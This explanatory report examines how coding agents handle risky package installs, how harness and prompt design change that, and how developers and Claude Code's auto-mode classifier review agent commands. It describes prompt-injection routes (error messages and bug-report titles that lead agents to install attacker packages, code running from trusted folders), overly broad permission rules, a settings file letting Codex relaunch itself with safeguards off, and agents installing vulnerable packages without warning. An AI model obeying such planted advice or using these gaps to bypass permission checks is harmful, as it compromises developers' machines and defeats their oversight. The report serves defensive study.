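The agents caught an untrusted source in 35% of runs, and nearly a third of those catches came from Opus in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf suspect, but didn't test, that the models' training data explains the contrast with misspelled package names. Security advisories often list misspelled packages, whereas companies routinely use extra indexes.

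Opus refused one of these packages after it downloaded the file without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected secrets. Inspecting a package before installing it is a good habit, but it checks the contents more than the source. If the code had looked harmless, Opus might have installed the package from the untrusted server.

#### Versions

All nine pairings installed the vulnerable version, in all 270 runs. Opus named the flaw afterward in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven pairings never mentioned it.

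Counting Opus's warnings as failures seems harsh. The project specified that exact version, and a different one might have broken it. Bagmar and Saraf themselves point out that a vulnerable package, unlike a malicious one, does nothing harmful during installation, so the developer still has time to replace it. The silent installs are harder to defend because they give the developer no reason to check the package.

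The researchers also asked Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable packages in each of three ecosystems. With Python's pip and Rust's Cargo, neither model mentioned any flaws. With npm, which prints a security report after installing, Opus relayed the warning all 20 times and GPT-5.5 did so once. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that models don't mention flaws when the installer doesn't report them. But Opus had named flaws in most of its earlier Python runs in Claude Code, where pip didn't report them either. The second test used a 2026 set of advisories, so some of the flaws may have been too recent to appear in the models' training data.

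### The same model in a different harness

To find out how much the harness matters, Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 an identical project in two harnesses. The README pointed to an untrusted index running on the same machine. Opus caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. If the harness made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 9,000 experiments.

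Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern when the untrusted index was at a public web address. It caught the problem in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI.

Neither harness is therefore safer in general, and a security score for a model alone can be badly misleading. A developer who read that Opus always caught the first index, then used Opus in Copilot CLI, would have been unprotected in about 70% of runs. In the meltdown study, results for GPT-5 with `sudo` access also depended on the harness. Results for a model and harness pairing can also go out of date when the harness changes. For example, Claude Code began making auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026, two months after these tests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

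It's less clear which part of the harness made the difference. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause for approval before each command, and the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's standing instructions, but they didn't test either feature separately. Nobody was present to approve commands, and Haiku installed the same package in Claude Code in all ten runs, so the pause can't have been enough by itself. Changing the harness also changes the tools and how they are presented to the model.

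The local index is also a debatable test of security. Developers often run one for legitimate testing, and Bagmar and Saraf excluded this scenario from their later prompt experiments because an agent could reasonably assume the server was a development copy. Some of the 21 misses may therefore have started from the same assumption, although the harness clearly changed what Opus did.

### Why agents refused an install that an error message suggested

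In one scenario, the program was set to fail with an error message that recommended installing a package. No agent installed it in any of the 90 runs. But in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), a demonstration for 0DIN, Claude Code followed an error's advice and gave an attacker control of the developer's account.

The two results are compatible because the agents had different evidence. In Bagmar and Saraf's scenario, the recommended package was missing from both the README and the dependency list, and the project already contained the module that the error listed as missing. The agents cited these facts when they refused. In the 0DIN demonstration, the error repeated a step from the project's setup notes and named the project's own tool, so it matched everything the agent could check it against.

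The agents check whether an error message's advice fits the rest of the project, but they don't seem to distrust error messages in general. This check helps only if the attacker hasn't also written the rest of the project. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes a bug report whose title was written to look like a tool error and could get Claude Code to install a package. That agent was sorting bug reports, so it probably had no dependency list to check the package against.

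The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. All 90 runs used the same message about the same package, and Codex often found the project's own module first, in which case the error did not appear.

### Security advice in the prompt

Bagmar and Saraf next added security advice to the request. They tested three versions, each with five runs on each of the three Codex models, using a project whose dependency list contained an untrusted index. Without advice, the agents caught the untrusted index in none of the runs. They caught it in 33% of runs with a general request to be careful, 87% with advice to verify names and sources, and 93% with a specific warning about extra indexes.

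The first increase may not mean much, because in the main experiment the same models caught this problem in 9 of 30 runs without advice. The later increases are too large to explain that way.

None of the three versions helped with a vulnerable package version. One agent remarked that the version was "quite old" and installed it anyway. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known flaws, it refused in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The model could evidently identify the flaw but didn't reliably check for it unless told to. A developer can write one instruction to check names, sources and versions, but it won't cover risks the developer didn't anticipate.

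Asking for a security review after installation also exposed the malicious package, but only after its code had run. Sonnet installed the package in all ten runs, then identified it every time when asked to review what it had installed.

### A fixed check before installation

A check that runs outside the model works even if the model doesn't initiate it. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook for Claude Code, about 400 lines of Python, that inspects each `pip install` command before the shell runs it. The hook compares package names with those of popular packages, and checks that each package exists and is at least 30 days old. It looks for untrusted indexes in the command and in requirements files, and for attempts to redirect pip's settings. It also looks up pinned versions in OSV, a public database of known vulnerabilities. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command and gives the agent the reason.

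The hook caught ten of the eleven scenarios the researchers tried. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a package, because the package was real and had nothing visibly wrong with it. Agents had refused that package every time, but they never refused the vulnerable versions that the hook caught, so the hook and the agents' own judgment complement each other. The hook should also help with the unclaimed package names in companies' documentation, because it would block an unregistered name and keep blocking it for 30 days after a stranger registered it.

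#### False alarms

The name and source checks wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages, all because their names resemble another package's. The test favors the checks, because packages on the official index can't trigger the untrusted-source check. Footpath's map package would trigger it, and so would PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, when a project installs it from PyTorch's own index. Bagmar and Saraf found that index's address in over 10,000 requirements files. A developer can add such indexes to the trusted list, but somebody has to decide which ones belong there.

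#### What the hook doesn't cover

Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook on scenarios they had built it to catch, and they acknowledge that this doesn't measure how well it handles new ones. They also didn't test it against an attacker who knows about the hook and tries to avoid it.

The hook also checks only `pip install` and `uv pip install` commands. `uv sync` takes package names from the project's files and bypasses the hook. This case is realistic, since the study's request told agents to use uv. The researchers recommend that a finished product check the full list of packages the installer has selected. PyPA documents a dry-run option that prints this list without installing anything. It's best to combine this option with the wheels-only setting, because otherwise pip may have to run a source package's build code to find its dependencies.

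Existing protections have similar gaps. Claude Code's auto mode allows installs from the project's own dependency list, so it would allow a bad source in that list. The rules that Willison quoted in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) didn't extend this approval to package names the agent had chosen itself. When agents such as Claude and Codex write code on GitHub's site, GitHub checks new dependencies against its database of known flaws (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026), but this check doesn't cover installs on a developer's laptop. GitHub (2026) offers a lookup tool for local agents, but the agent uses it when the developer asks.

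### Old versions and very new ones

Agents sometimes pick a bad version even when the documentation didn't lead them to it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that agents chose versions with known flaws in 2.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for people. The flawed versions that agents chose were also harder to fix. 36.8% of them required moving to a new major version, which often breaks existing code, compared with 12.9% for people.

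Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested a hook for this problem on newer models. The hook compares each dependency that an agent declares with the latest release, blocks outdated or nonexistent ones and gives the agent a replacement. Without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, the agents corrected 93% and 96% of such runs, respectively.

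Most of the outdated versions were in files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project. Both models chose an outdated version there every time. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. An outdated version isn't always vulnerable, and a few of the choices were deliberate, for example to support an old version of Java.

DeepSeek sometimes mistook the hook's correction for a prompt injection because the correction recommended releases newer than the model's training data, and two runs failed as a result. DeepSeek's harness, OpenCode, had passed on the message as a tool error without identifying its source. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat them as the user's, and Opus accepted them. A safety check therefore has to identify itself in a way the model can trust, or the skepticism that protects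 agents from bad error messages will also lead them to reject the check's corrections.

Always installing the latest release also carries a risk. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting to language models, and Bagmar and Saraf report more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. A hook that requires the newest version could have led agents to install the malware. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it, and pip can also ignore recent uploads. Sharma and colleagues object that delays leave projects on outdated versions for longer. GitHub exempts security fixes from the wait, which seems a sensible rule for coding agents too.

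## How closely developers check what they approve

A hook like Bagmar and Saraf's covers only package installs. For the other steps in an install guide, such as a `sudo` command or a change to a startup file, many developers rely on permission prompts. Most developers say they take the risky prompts seriously, but in a large experiment, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands that appeared in their prompts.

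### What developers say about sudo and permission prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Root access was one of the clearest limits participants set on agents. One interviewee's rule was "You cannot sudo anything." Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root or `sudo` access, while 23.4% said they would never let one delete files.

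The respondents were less strict about reading the prompts. 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. (These add up to more than 100%, so a few people must have chosen more than one answer.)

Many developers check some requests more carefully than others. 76.6% said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if the developer can recognize a risky request at a glance. In an install command, the only warning sign may be one misspelled package name or the address of an extra package index at the end of a long line. Someone skimming the command would probably think it was routine.

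Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Eight of the 115 respondents hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, and the researchers didn't ask them the permission questions. The rest were unpaid volunteers the team found through its contacts and social media, and people who volunteer for a survey like this probably care more about the subject than most.

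A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Researchers call this approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many similar permission prompts. One interviewee said of an agent's requests, "After that, I stopped caring." Another described time pressure rather than fatigue, saying that with three hours left to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything. Time pressure can affect the first prompt of the day as much as the fiftieth. Developers seem especially prone to it during setup, because they usually want to finish the install and start on something else.

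### Careful code review and careless approval

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. It found little sign that developers who review an agent's code carefully also review its actions more carefully. The share was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and 67% among the others. This difference could easily be chance, although the survey is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

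The 64% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often approved even one type of action without close review, and there is nothing wrong with approving a familiar test command quickly. The shares for single types were lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, with destructive or privileged commands in between. At least a fifth of the developers therefore often approved destructive or privileged commands without close review, which is much harder to defend.

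This is compatible with 56.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents saying they would never grant root access. The surveys reached different people, and nearly half of those respondents hadn't ruled root out. Wu and colleagues' category is also broader, because it includes destructive commands that don't need root.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of a file next to the old ones, were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt for a shell command usually offers nothing comparable, because it shows the command but not which files it will change.

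In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more without close review. The researchers found no link between autonomy and the use of other safeguards. Few developers had a way to catch a hasty approval later, because only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

#### Developers who knew of incidents were no more careful

Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no incidents or concerns. The odds of approving actions this way were about three times as high in the first group, and 2.76 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and where they were recruited.

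The survey doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because it asked about both at the same time and so doesn't show which came first. Someone who approves commands hastily is more likely to have had an incident of their own, so carelessness may explain the awareness. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, and the adjustment only partly accounts for this because two developers who use agents daily may give them very different work. People also differ in how many boxes they tick in a survey, which could contribute to the link.

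The finding gives some reason to doubt that warnings alone will make developers read prompts, as does another result from the same survey. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers did.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

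In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether developers who look at a permission prompt would notice a bad command, which surveys can't show. A research vendor hired 1,053 people for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If a participant approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

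The testers refused the command 143 times, or in 13.6% of cases. The model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
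|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that these testers would have added little to the automatic reviewer. If either the reviewer or a tester could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Willison points out that auto mode alone would still let through 11% of the commands. Adding a check by a person like these testers would have reduced that only to 10.4%.

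The testers also did worse on the commands that the automatic reviewer failed to block. They refused only 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Perhaps the same commands were hard for both. If so, a developer can't assume that a person and a model will catch each other's mistakes.

#### How much of this was fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop among testers fits what developers say about approval fatigue, and 50 prompts is not unusual for a long agent session in Manual mode.

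Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the figures compare different people and don't show how any one person's attention changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the study assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure, because most people missed the command even when they were fresh. If everyone had done as well as the early group, the testers would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 870. Reducing the number of prompts may therefore help less than people who complain about approval fatigue usually expect.

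### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers were working on an assigned task in somebody else's environment, so no approval could have damaged their own files. A developer about to run a `sudo` command on the laptop that holds their photos and SSH keys has a much better reason to read it. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

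It isn't entirely clear who they were, either. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while the caption of its chart, which Willison describes, calls them developers. A professional website tester might not recognize a dangerous shell command even after reading it carefully.

#### People who caught more

People did far better in two other studies. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats.

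Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it handled email, travel and purchases. Nobody had asked for 7 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions, more than four times the testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment.

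One likely reason is that the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved, so participants did not have to work out what a shell command would do. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do, which may have made them more cautious.

The share of bad actions probably mattered too. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions went beyond the request, and about 34% of the commands in Wauters's game were threats. Someone who sees a bad action every few prompts soon learns to look for the next one. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among otherwise ordinary prompts, which is much closer to real work. Wauters makes the same point about the game, whose players also knew they were being tested.

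These comparisons don't prove that any one difference caused the gap, because the tasks, the people and the stakes all varied. In Yan's study, 88% of the people who had to approve every action allowed an unrequested phone call to an airport, which isn't dangerous. Excluding that call, this group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Yan's study gives another reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. In one group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the request. Although most of the prompts they saw deserved a refusal, these participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. The session was too short for anyone to get very tired, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave at the end of a working day.

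#### An interested party

Anthropic developed auto mode and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The company earns money when agents work longer without stopping, and it advertises that customers who use auto mode get more done. An outside vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say who chose the dangerous commands or how many different ones there were. If there were only ten, for example, the 89% would rest on the reviewer's judgment of those ten, however many testers saw each one.

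Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in this experiment, where a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Even if developers on their own machines caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch 54%, roughly what Yan's participants managed and well short of 89%. The result is convincing as a comparison with people who click through prompts, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than a developer who reads every command. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care.

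Anthropic also looked at sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The main objection to the experiment doesn't apply here, because these users had something to lose. But they had chosen their own mode, and people who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The rates also apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

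None of these studies measured how developers respond to a `sudo` prompt during an install. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands but doesn't report results by type. Developers may well refuse `sudo` more often than other dangerous commands, since the word is easy to spot and many say they draw the line there.

### The 97% approval rate

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported in March. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, found almost the same rate for Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. In one week of interactive command-line sessions, 15.8% of Kiro's tool calls triggered a permission prompt, and users approved 97.1% of those prompts.

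Many users may be approving prompts by reflex, as Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests. But the rate alone is weak evidence of this, because nearly all prompts are for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve.

Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts, of which 5 are dangerous. Like most people, the developer also refuses some harmless commands, say 25, perhaps because the agent has picked the wrong file or there is a quicker way. A perfectly careful developer would refuse all 5 dangerous commands too, for a total of 30 refusals and an approval rate of 97.0%. A developer who catches dangerous commands only as often as Anthropic's testers did would refuse, on average, fewer than one of the five, for a total of about 26 refusals and an approval rate of 97.4%.

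More generally, if *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the developer refuses, and *r* the share of harmless prompts that the developer refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*r*.

When *p* is small, *c* hardly affects the approval rate, although *c* is the number that matters for safety. The two developers in the example differ greatly in how well they protect their machines, but their approval rates are less than half a percentage point apart. Unless more than 3% of the prompts were dangerous, an approval rate of 97% would not prove that people were approving dangerous commands.

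The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. People may have become less careful between March and August, or agents may have proposed fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse.

A better argument from Anthropic is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The same users evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But a plan can be wrong in many ways unrelated to safety, and rejecting one is an ordinary part of deciding what to build. A command that runs the tests usually gives users much less to object to. The experiment is far stronger evidence of inattention than either rate, because everyone in it saw a command they should have refused.

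### Standing approvals and bypassed prompts

Developers can also avoid the prompts. One way is a standing approval, a saved rule that lets a class of commands run without a further prompt, like the one in the ninth step of Footpath's guide. Most standing approvals are created less deliberately than that one. UpGuard (2026), a security company, explains that Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions. To be useful, the rule has to cover more than the exact command the user has just read, and it may let a program run with any arguments. Developers can also start a session in a mode that skips the prompts.

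| Source | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active command-line users of Claude Code, June 2026 | Had created a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code users | Had ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Anthropic | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Giri and Raina | Interactive Kiro command-line sessions in one week | Started with all tools trusted | 13.4% |
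| UpGuard | 18,470 Claude Code settings files on GitHub | Allowed any `rm` command, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| UpGuard | The same files | Allowed any Python command | 14.5% |
| UpGuard | The same files | Contained any rule forbidding something | 1.1% |

The 62% includes anyone who has ever clicked "don't ask again", even for a single harmless command, so it doesn't mean that most users work without prompts. The 25% is more informative because it is a share of sessions, but some of those sessions may have run in a container or on a spare machine, where skipping the prompts is much safer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

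UpGuard's files come from developers who published settings that normally stay on their own machines, and they may be less careful than other developers. UpGuard counts each file as one user, but each file belongs to a project, and one developer may have several projects. UpGuard also sells security products, but anyone can collect public files and repeat the count.

#### Rules that allow more than they seem to

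A rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files, contact a server or start other programs. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow every shell command outright, and another 43% have rules of this kind for Python, Node or similar programs. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of the 49.5% who have created rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule has one that allows nearly anything. Otherwise, about a quarter of all users do. Anthropic says the share is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

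These rules still apply in Manual mode, so a developer who switches to that mode to check an unfamiliar project more closely may see fewer prompts than expected.

These rules can also bypass the limit that developers say matters most to them. A developer who would never approve a `sudo` command may have told the harness months ago to allow any Python command. If `sudo` works without a password on that machine, as it did in Jha and colleagues' tests, a Python install script can run it without the harness asking for approval.

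Wu and colleagues didn't ask about saved rules, so their survey probably understates how many actions run without close review. An action that a saved rule approves gets no review, and a developer may not think of it when answering a question about approvals.

#### Watching instead of approving

Some developers may have stopped approving each step because they prefer to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said that they supervise agents in this way. New users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues note that, in Anthropic's records, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often.

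That can work well for writing code, where a developer who notices a bad edit can undo it, but it works less well for setup commands. An install script can copy a key to a server or change the ownership of a system folder in a second or two, before anyone watching can read the line and press stop. Among the developers in the survey, 65% interrupted because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

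## Designing permission prompts and automatic review

Nobody can reliably stop a fast install script by watching it, so either a person or a second model has to decide whether to allow the command before it runs. A person makes that decision using what the permission prompt shows.

### What a prompt for a setup command should show

Anthropic's example of a Claude Code permission prompt shows the developer a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test` and a notice that the command requires approval. This is enough for a test command, but before approving a command that changes the machine, a developer also needs to know what privileges it uses, what it changes outside the project, how to undo it and which document it came from.

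The table shows the third step of Footpath's guide in a bare prompt of this kind and in an improved one.

| | Bare prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Install image library | Install image library |
| Command | `sudo apt install libvips-dev` | `sudo apt install libvips-dev` |
| Rights | Not stated | Root |
| Changes outside the project | Not stated | Adds this package and the others it needs to system folders, for all users |
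| How to undo it | Not stated | `sudo apt remove libvips-dev`, then `sudo apt autoremove` for the leftovers |
| Where it came from | Not stated | Step 3 of the install guide you asked the agent to follow |
| Alternative | Not stated | A Python package with the library built in, inside `.venv` |
| Choices | Yes; yes, and don't ask again; no | Yes, once; no, try the alternative; no, and don't use root for this job |

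Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and the line about the source helps with this. If the developer asked for Footpath's guide and the prompt lists the source as an error message or a page three links away, the developer can easily see the mismatch. The two kinds of refusal follow their recommendation to separate rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. A developer who refuses only the `apt` command may get another request for root a minute later. In Claude Code, a rough equivalent is the comment a developer can attach to a refusal, which the agent receives as the reason.

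The agent writes its own descriptions of commands, so an agent that a README has misled may describe a harmful step as routine. Anthropic removes these descriptions from what its automatic reviewer reads, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, but a person still sees them above the command. The harness could produce most of the other lines in the prompt without the model. It can detect `sudo`, search for the same command in the files the agent has read, and have `apt` simulate the install to list the packages without installing them. For a script that nobody has read, most lines should read "unknown".

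Better prompts alone won't solve the problem. Even with the plain-language prompts in Yan's study, people who reviewed every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Longer prompts also take more time to read, so they make sense only for the few steps that change the machine.

### What a standing approval covers

The second choice in Anthropic's example tells Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test` followed by anything. This saves a rule in the repository's local settings that applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository, whereas an approval to edit files ends with the session. If the developer saves an approval for a chain of commands, Claude Code creates a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

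Claude Code's permission rules match the text of a command, with an asterisk standing for any text. Shortening `git log *` to `git *` extends a rule from one harmless subcommand to everything git can do. A rule allowing `python *` effectively allows any command, because it fixes only the interpreter's name. Even a rule forbidding `rm` won't stop a Python program from deleting files, because Claude Code checks the command the agent wrote, not what the program does afterward.

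Even people who build coding agents write permission rules that are too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with `python`. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with safeguards off. The paper recommends narrow rules instead, such as one allowing `cargo test`.

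Narrow rules still need some care. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` lists under `test`, so in a stranger's project, a rule allowing it approves the stranger's code, including any later changes. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the developer may just have been tired.

A saved rule can also add a prompt. In Claude Code, a rule to ask takes precedence over any rule to allow, and according to Anthropic it triggers a prompt even in auto mode. A developer who wants to decide on every root command can add such a rule for commands that begin with `sudo`. The rule also applies when the `sudo` command is part of a longer chain, but not when it is inside a script that the agent runs.

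### What "trust this folder" covers

Many harnesses ask whether the developer trusts a folder before starting work in it. The answer mostly determines whether the project's own configuration takes effect. Anthropic explains that Claude Code doesn't apply permission rules committed to the repository until the developer trusts the folder. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, applies the same condition to skills, hooks, tool permissions and AGENTS.md. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI doesn't connect to outside tool servers in an untrusted folder, and it asks before running any tool there, even if the developer has turned on automatic acceptance everywhere else.

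Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) reported that trusting a folder can allow its code to run before the developer types anything. In tests of Codex and Claude Code, code from a trusted repository ran without a response from the model or approval of a shell command. A harness starts some programs itself, and a project's settings can influence which ones. Permission prompts are for actions that the model proposes, so the trust question was the developer's only warning.

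Codex loads a project's hooks only if the developer trusts the project, and OpenAI has added a second check that requires the developer to review each hook's exact definition before it can run. But Datadog Security Labs points out that this review doesn't cover the contents of a script the hook starts, and it found another route that didn't need a hook.

Datadog sells a monitoring product for coding agents, but its main advice doesn't require one. It recommends treating a decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The usual trust prompt, "Do you trust this folder?", makes the developer decide without giving them anything to check. It would be much more informative if it listed what the project will do, as in "This project will start two programs and allow five commands without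 asking."

### Alternatives to asking every time

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They identified three common aims: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. None of the 21 fully achieved all three. These aims can conflict because a precise rule usually takes effort to write, and a model that writes one from a casual request may get it wrong. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others learned from users' decisions but gave users no way to prevent or undo that learning.

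The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Codex and the Claude chatbot but not Claude Code. They found that most either asked for approval often or relied on an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. For example, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its email permission was set to "Needs approval". Codex did better because users could see the setting for its automatic review and turn it off. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date, but the test shows that a permission setting's label may not match what the software does.

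Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 users about sharing data with agents and used the results to design a preliminary prediction model. This approach might suit data sharing, where people's preferences differ, but it seems less suitable for root commands, because a model trained on careless approvals would repeat that pattern.

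#### Rules written in advance

Writing the rules before the work starts should help, since nobody is in a hurry yet. Yan tested this with 35 people, who each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action by a simulated assistant: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

This group blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved every action individually. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

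The 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked, so the gap can't be explained by those rules removing the worst actions and leaving people right to approve more of the rest. People may have felt that setting rules had already made them safe, but Yan's study can't establish the reason. Stated preferences were also a poor guide, since 17 of the 35 approved at least one action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

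Yan recruited 19 of the 35 participants after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat. The first 16, who were randomly assigned, did even worse relative to the group that approved every action. The rules were also very broad. "Never delete anything" would have blocked useful deletions, so "ask" was a reasonable choice there. For reading private information, "never" would have blocked every attempt without affecting the requested work, but only 10 people chose it.

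Requiring the agent to ask before it runs `sudo` helps only if the developer refuses harmful commands. When a setup job has no good reason to do something, such as changing the agent's own permission settings, forbidding it is safer than asking the developer to approve it.

### How Claude Code reviews actions automatically

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the developer's saved rules, except for very broad ones. It then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to a separate classifier model. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favors blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged.

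The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and other tool calls, and the project's CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, it doesn't receive tool results, such as the text of a README or web page. Malicious text there therefore can't influence it directly. A separate check scans this text before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

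A drawback of this design for setup jobs is that the classifier has no information about whether a command like `sudo apt install libvips-dev` came from the project's guide, an error message or the model's own memory. It can't use the line in the improved prompt that gives the source. The classifier does receive CLAUDE.md, which gives developers another reason to read that file before starting work on a stranger's project.

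#### What it refuses

Anthropic's built-in rules absolutely prohibit only one action, sending sensitive data such as code or secrets outside the trusted environment. To do that, the developer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The other blocks apply by default, but the developer can override them by naming the exact action. They cover piped install scripts, commands with a flag that disables a safety check, changes that point a package registry at an unfamiliar host, and changes to the agent's own permissions.

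The published list has no entry for `sudo`. Installing a project's declared dependencies is allowed, but a system library usually isn't declared in a lock file. So in auto mode, the classifier determines whether Footpath's third step runs, unless the developer has set a rule that always requires approval.

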